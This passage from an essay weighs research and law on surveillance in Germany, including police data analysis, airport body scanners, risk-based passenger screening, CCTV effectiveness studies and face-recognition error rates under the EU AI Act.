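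According to the Court, how serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data and on what the software is allowed to do with them. If the interference is serious, the police need signs of a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty. Lawmakers may set a lower threshold if they limit the data and the methods strictly enough. Neither state had done so. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to write a new one.

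Ammicht Quinn had rejected the linking of data "without cause or suspicion" seven years before the judgment, which gives that phrase a more usable meaning. The Court is also more permissive than her absolute ban, since it allows limited kinds of analysis before any concrete danger exists.

After a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen in August 2024, the federal government proposed letting federal police analyse their data automatically and compare faces with pictures from the internet. According to the Goethe-Institut interview, Rehak thought it highly doubtful that these powers would have prevented the attack, and he thought the government wanted to look capable of acting. He also said that almost all types of crime in Germany were falling, but the police had recorded more violent crime in 2023 than in any year since 2007.

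The Bundestag passed the bill in October 2024, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, refused its consent. A companion law did take effect, and it allows the migration authorities to search the internet with photographs of asylum seekers who have no valid passport. The coalition that took office in 2025 revived the plans for the police, which were still drafts at the end of that year. The EU's AI Act sets a further limit. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

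Baden-Württemberg, where Ammicht Quinn was once a state councillor, legalised automated police data analysis in November 2025. Its police had signed a contract for Palantir's software that spring, before any law allowed them to use it. The case illustrates why she relies more on checks than on trust, though the checks arguably worked, since the police had to wait for parliament.

### What she adds to the legal tradition

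Data protection law mostly deals with what the state does to an individual. Ammicht Quinn also considers how the burdens of a measure fall on different groups. In the closing chapter of the 2016 report, she calls prevention fair if the people it restricts also benefit from it, and unfair if it restricts some people so that others can benefit. She calls it unjust if belonging to a group is enough to put someone under suspicion.

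In 2006 the Constitutional Court limited the computer searches that police had used to look for Islamist "sleepers" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it noted that searches aimed at Muslims could stigmatise them. But discrimination was one of several considerations in a judgment about data protection, whereas Ammicht Quinn treats it as a separate reason to reject a measure.

A lawyer assessing the law on asylum seekers can ask whether an internet face search is necessary to establish someone's identity and whether the authorities delete the results. Under her test, the government would also have to explain why asylum seekers should be subject to these searches when the federal police are not yet allowed to carry them out on suspects. It may be able to do so, because the authorities have to know who is applying and an applicant without papers may gain from proving who they are.

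She also asks what kind of society people want to live in. A court decides whether the constitution permits a law, but a permissible law can still be a bad idea. Ammicht Quinn and Pabst feared a society that treats privacy as dispensable whenever people are afraid. They thought such a society would lose the ability to examine how it weighs its values.

### When people prefer security

Asking people what society they want raises a difficulty, because many seem to want more security and less privacy. The Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen's *Wieso uns Sicherheit wichtiger ist als Privatsphäre* (2024) reports that 62 per cent of German adults said their security mattered more to them than their privacy, up from 46 per cent in 2013. The share was 72 per cent among people over 65 and still 57 per cent among those under 30. The foundation, an initiative of the tobacco company BAT, based the figures on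 a representative online survey of 2,000 people. It quoted Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, as saying that without security everything else is nothing.

The survey is good evidence of a general mood but weak evidence of what people thought about any particular measure. Respondents ranked two broad goods, one illustrated by crime and terrorism and the other by cameras and the surveillance of emails. Someone who liked cameras at the station but did not want the police reading their emails could not say so. The question also did not specify whether the surveillance would make anyone safer. The revelations about foreign intelligence services, also in 2013, may have made privacy unusually popular.

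Ammicht Quinn had already argued that people who would give up their own privacy cannot give up other people's, and the survey asked about "my" security and "my" privacy. She also holds that privacy is part of what a secure society protects, so the survey's choice between the two is partly false. In her chapter of the 2016 report, Jessica Heesen adds that people's feelings of insecurity are part of their own freedom but give them no claim on the state. She quotes the legal scholar Christoph Gusy, who argues that the state is not even allowed to aim at making everybody feel safe all the time.

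These replies work against a government that cites a poll instead of giving reasons, but they are less effective against a parliament that has debated a measure, kept within the constitution and decided that most people want it. Such a parliament is also answering the question of what society people want to live in, though Ammicht Quinn can say that its answer is a bad one and that the minority is still owed a justification.

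## Whether surveillance works and who bears its costs

Giving up privacy for security makes sense only if a measure makes people safer, and the Tübingen ethicists often had to assume that it would. In *Terahertz-Detektionssysteme* (2011), the final report of the THEBEN project, Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues assumed that body scanners would work as their developers intended. They noted that a smaller gain in security would change their assessment.

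### Body scanners

Metal detectors miss ceramic knives and plastic explosives, but a body scanner's waves can reveal both. When Germans first argued about "naked scanners" in 2008, they objected mainly to the images. Developers responded with software that analyses the image and shows the guard only a stick figure, marked wherever it detects something. Opposition weakened after a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit at Christmas 2009.

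The stick figure protects most travellers, but it does little for people who wear something under their clothes that they cannot take off. The software of the time could detect an object but hardly ever identify it, so it could flag an incontinence pad, a breast prosthesis or a stoma bag (which collects waste from an artificial bowel outlet) just as it would flag explosives. The mark then directs the guard to what the traveller is hiding. Many of these people would have passed a metal detector unnoticed, although travellers with metal implants are better off with the scanner.

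Hagendorff (2015), in *Technikethische Werte im Konflikt*, an article from the successor project KRETA, traces the problem to the software's template of a symmetrical "normal" body. The software compares each scan with this template and raises an alarm where the two differ. Even sweat can cause an alarm, because water absorbs the waves. The software uses separate male and female templates, so a transgender traveller may have to disclose their sex to a stranger. Gender-neutral software was possible, but it cost more and slowed each scan by a few seconds.

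THEBEN recommended that scanners produce abstract figures automatically, store no images and never scan people secretly. It also recommended studying the health effects and letting anyone choose a different check without giving a reason or coming under suspicion. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues accepted scanners at airports on these conditions. They thought only a concrete threat could justify scanners in schools or on trains, and they ruled them out for public squares.

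KRETA ran until May 2014, according to *Forschungsprojekt KRETA*, the record of its final report. Hagendorff also called for an opt-out and full information about how the scanners work. He went further than THEBEN, suspecting that the side effects might be a reason not to use scanners at all.

The opt-out offers limited help, because people who decline the scan go through a metal detector and a pat-down, which can also reveal a stoma bag. The choice is still worth having, since some people would rather be touched than scanned and others prefer the scan.

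The federal police tested two scanners on volunteers at Hamburg airport from September 2010 to July 2011. The government confirmed the alarm figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erfolgloser Feldtest mit Körperscannern in Hamburg* (2011), its reply to questions from the Left Party. In 49 per cent of checks the scanners raised a needless alarm, often because of a fold in someone's clothes. In 15 per cent the alarm was justified, in 5 per cent nobody found a cause, and in 31 per cent there was no alarm. So 69 per cent of checks set off an alarm, and only 22 per cent of those alarms were justified.

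Even that figure overstates how well the scanners worked, since only some of the objects that guards found were forbidden on aircraft. The trial also did not measure how much the scanners missed, because guards did not search people who set off no alarm. Interior minister Hans-Peter Friedrich, who later called security a "super basic right", decided to wait for better machines.

The government still thought that scanners could make checks more effective and more comfortable. It said that sensitive machines tend to raise many alarms, but that better software can reduce the alarms without making the machines miss more. One update during the trial had cut the alarm rate by about five percentage points. German airports later introduced newer scanners, so the Hamburg figures are weak evidence about today's machines. But fewer alarms overall would not necessarily help the travellers THEBEN's researchers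 were worried about. A traveller with a stoma may face the same search on every trip, unlike someone whose shirt happened to be creased.

### Smart security

Everyone who enters a body scanner goes through the same procedure. Smart security ends this equal treatment by sorting passengers into risk groups, so that guards can check some more thoroughly than others. The data might include how someone paid for a ticket, what they told a "known traveller" programme or how they behave at the checkpoint. Software looks for patterns in many people's data and uses them to estimate the risk each passenger poses, and passengers may not be told the result.

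Two trade associations, one for airlines and one for airports, had promoted smart security in a joint project since December 2013. For *How Smart Is “Smart Security”?*, Baur-Ahrens, Krüger and colleagues (2015) studied industry documents and held eight interviews with eleven people from German authorities, airlines, airports, data protection offices and campaign groups. They also approached companies that develop the technology, but none would talk to them. The researchers do not claim their sample is representative, and the interviews are better evidence of what people wanted from smart security than of whether it works.

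Supporters of sorting airport passengers promised better security, lower costs and a more pleasant journey. When the interviewers pressed for detail, interviewees talked mostly about costs. One said that the idea was "to keep the security level as it is" while airports saved money. Some airports reportedly spent a quarter of their budget on security and expected passenger numbers to double by 2035. Other interviewees said that the German police had not asked for passenger sorting and had no plans to do it. Some also doubted that it would save money, because somebody has to pay for collecting and analysing the data.

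Saving money is a respectable aim, and passengers gain from shorter queues. But Baur-Ahrens and colleagues argue that sorting passengers by risk is discriminatory by design, since its purpose is to treat groups differently. Every harmless member of a high-risk group must undergo the additional checks.

They also warn that the sorting can produce results that seem to justify it. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 passengers, including ten who carry something forbidden. If guards search half of one group and a twentieth of the other, they will find an average of 5 carriers in the first and 0.5 in the second. The first group then looks ten times as dangerous, although both have the same number of carriers. Comparing finds per search would expose the mistake, so this is a stronger argument for independent audits than against all sorting.

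According to the report, the industry should prove that more security is needed, and regulators should establish who is accountable and let passengers appeal to an independent body. If the aim is to save money, the report favors varying the thoroughness of checks at random. No group then bears more than its share of the checks, and an attacker cannot learn which group to imitate. The drawback is that guards spend time on people whom a good prediction would have let through, but attackers are so rare that it is very hard to find out whether a prediction is good.

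### Cameras and crime

Cameras could prevent crime by deterring people or by allowing someone to intervene. Tobias Matzner is sceptical about both in his chapter on cameras for Ammicht Quinn and colleagues. He argues that drunk or furious people rarely weigh the risk of getting caught, and that people who plan a crime carefully will plan around the camera. Intervening requires somebody to watch the video live. One person can sensibly follow one to four screens, but control rooms often assign far more.

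His main evidence is a 2009 review by the criminologists Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, which compared about 40 studies. He reports that they found a preventive effect only in car parks, where operators had often improved the lighting as well. In the review, crime fell by 51 per cent in car parks but by only 7 per cent in town centres, and the fall in town centres could have been due to chance.

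A larger 2019 review by Eric Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Amanda Thomas was more favourable. They examined about 80 evaluations and found 13 per cent less crime in areas with cameras than in comparable areas without them. The reduction was 37 per cent in car parks and 12 per cent in residential areas. Cameras worked better when staff watched them actively and when other measures accompanied them. The researchers found reductions in property crime and drug crime but no significant effect on violent crime, which people often have in mind when they call for cameras after an attack.

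Matzner's "only in car parks" is therefore out of date, but his caution about violence still holds. It is also unclear where cameras work best. In a 2017 review limited to seven randomised and natural experiments, Gustav Alexandrie found crime reductions of 24 to 28 per cent in streets and urban underground stations, but none in car parks.

Matzner adds that surveillance often just moves crime elsewhere. This can happen, but it is not a general rule. A 2021 study by Santiago Gómez, Daniel Mejía and Santiago Tobón made use of the almost random way Medellín, Colombia, had chosen sites for new cameras. Crime fell at those sites and did not rise nearby. The city had not hired more people to watch the footage, so the cameras seem to have worked by deterring crime.

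He also considers it fairly certain that social measures prevent crime better than technical surveillance. In the same volume, Ammicht Quinn describes a Boston experiment in which boys who received years of help did worse than those left alone. This result is a good reason to test social programmes as strictly as cameras.

### Conformity and chilling effects

Koch, Held and colleagues (2015), in Ammicht Quinn's edited handbook *Intelligente Videoüberwachung*, discuss problems that arise when software analyses surveillance footage. Some systems learn what is usual in a place and raise an alarm when something deviates. Such a system might treat a person with a walking disability as a security risk because of their gait, much as a scanner singles out a prosthesis. A system that detects only blows would avoid most of this problem, because it reacts to an act rather than to a kind of person.

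According to the handbook, people are also likely to feel pressure to conform. Because operators keep the criteria secret to stop offenders from evading them, other people don't know what counts as normal either, and may behave more conventionally than the system requires. Koch and colleagues find this easier to justify in a high-security area with clear rules than in a market square, where people behave in many different ways.

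The evidence that cameras intimidate people is thin. Psychologists in the project behind the handbook ran laboratory experiments in which some participants learned that software was analysing the pictures. These participants felt more stress at first and avoided the monitored room more than people under ordinary cameras did, but they soon got used to it. Participants also expected more people to move away from a camera than actually did. The researchers knew of no studies specifically on intimidation by cameras. Their preliminary results suggested that being watched was not enough to intimidate people, although pointing out possible consequences might be.

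There is better evidence that surveillance of the internet changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism had dropped after Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013. This finding does not easily carry over to surveillance of public places, because reading alone at home is very different from crossing a square.

Supporters and critics of cameras both struggle to be consistent. If cameras deter offenders by making them feel watched, they probably also affect some harmless people, as the handbook notes. A critic who says that cameras hardly deter anyone must explain why they would make everybody else conform. Matzner can reply that an offender has a strong motive to ignore the camera and a passer-by does not, but this is a conjecture.

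### How many alarms are false

Matzner illustrates the difficulty of automatic face recognition with Berlin's main station, which has about 300,000 visitors a day. If cameras there compared every face with a list of wanted people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those not on it, they would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day, which he rightly considers unmanageable.

But he also says that 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct. This is a mistake, because the false-positive rate is the share of harmless visitors who set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. If ten wanted people pass through and the system catches them all, only ten of about 3,010 alarms, or 0.3 per cent, are correct. His mistake makes the imaginary system look far better than it is, so correcting it strengthens his argument.

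Real systems have since done much better than 1 per cent. The federal police tested face recognition on about 300 volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. The interior ministry reported that the software recognised more than 80 per cent of them and had a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the ministry of making the results look better than they were. At the ministry's reported rates, the main station would have up to 300 false alarms a day and eight correct ones.

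In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police. With a list of 10,000 wanted people, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 and recognised 89 per cent of those it should have found. The police reported only ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed in that year, so the last row of the table uses the laboratory's figure of 89 per cent.

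| Source of the error rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matzner's example | 3,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Südkreuz, official result | up to 300 | 8 | about 2.6% |
| British laboratory test | 50 | 9 | about 15% |
| London police, 2024–25 | 1 | 9 | about 90% |

The objection that false alarms would overwhelm guards no longer holds at the London rate. A German station might not achieve that rate, which depends on the length of the list, the lighting and how close a match the police require. But the London rate is three thousand times lower than Matzner's, so conditions could be much worse without false alarms overwhelming the guards.

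The share of correct alarms also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the police were looking only for terrorists, and one came through the station each year, one false alarm a day would mean that more than 99 per cent of alarms were wrong. Alarms are mostly correct in London because the police there look for many people wanted for ordinary offences. Face recognition therefore works better for finding these people than for catching terrorists, which is the purpose politicians usually give for it.

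### The police case and the law

The police officers interviewed for the handbook thought software might help officers, whose attention is limited, but did not expect it to solve crime. Their main concerns were violence and terrorism. The London figures support a stronger case, since police there made 962 arrests in the same year with the help of live face recognition. Officers searching a crowd from memory could hardly have matched that. Cameras can also help to solve crimes they failed to prevent.

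Software that recognises behaviour does not need to identify anyone. Police in Mannheim have been testing such a system with a Fraunhofer research institute since 2018. The software reduces people to moving stick figures and looks for blows, kicks and falls. An officer then views the scene and decides whether to send a patrol. The developers found it hard to train the software to distinguish violence from harmless movements, and the trial continued beyond the five years first planned.

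Hamburg tried the software on the Hansaplatz, a square near its main station, in 2023. It began a new trial there and on the neighbouring Hachmannplatz in September 2025, after the state changed its police law to let developers train the software on real footage. To show that the system prevents injuries, the police would have to compare these squares with similar ones where officers watch ordinary cameras, rather than just count alarms.

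The EU's AI Act has restricted live face recognition by the police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as abduction; to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must permit this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police in Frankfurt began using it under such a law in the district around the main station in July 2025.

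These limits rule out much of what makes the London system productive, since European police may not load every outstanding warrant. The ban does not cover systems like Mannheim's, which detect a punch without identifying who threw it. Searches of recorded footage fall under looser rules.

### What greater accuracy would not solve

Better software would almost completely resolve some of the objections from Tübingen. If a scanner could reliably recognise a stoma bag without showing the guard anything, its wearer could walk through like everyone else. THEBEN itself called for research into such object recognition. The machine would still detect something intimate, so the ban on storing images would matter as much as before.

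The police or a company can still use an accurate system for new purposes, and its accuracy makes doing so more tempting. Koch and colleagues describe how an authority might introduce intelligent cameras against terrorism, catch no terrorists, and then justify the cameras by their success against minor disorder. Matzner warns that footage recorded to prevent serious attacks could help to drive homeless people or teenagers out of a station, although nobody would have approved the cameras for that. Hamburg's use of footage to train software is a milder example, and the parliament there changed the law first. The AI Act addresses this danger directly by listing permitted purposes, but a later law could extend the list.

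Surveillance burdens minorities partly through its errors. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but better software could reduce any that exists. It would not settle where the police put the cameras or whose names go on the watchlist. Matzner points out that most people move through monitored stations untroubled, while a homeless person or a refugee may have good reason to feel differently and is seldom asked. Even an error-free system could watch the places where homeless people and refugees spend their days more closely than anywhere else.
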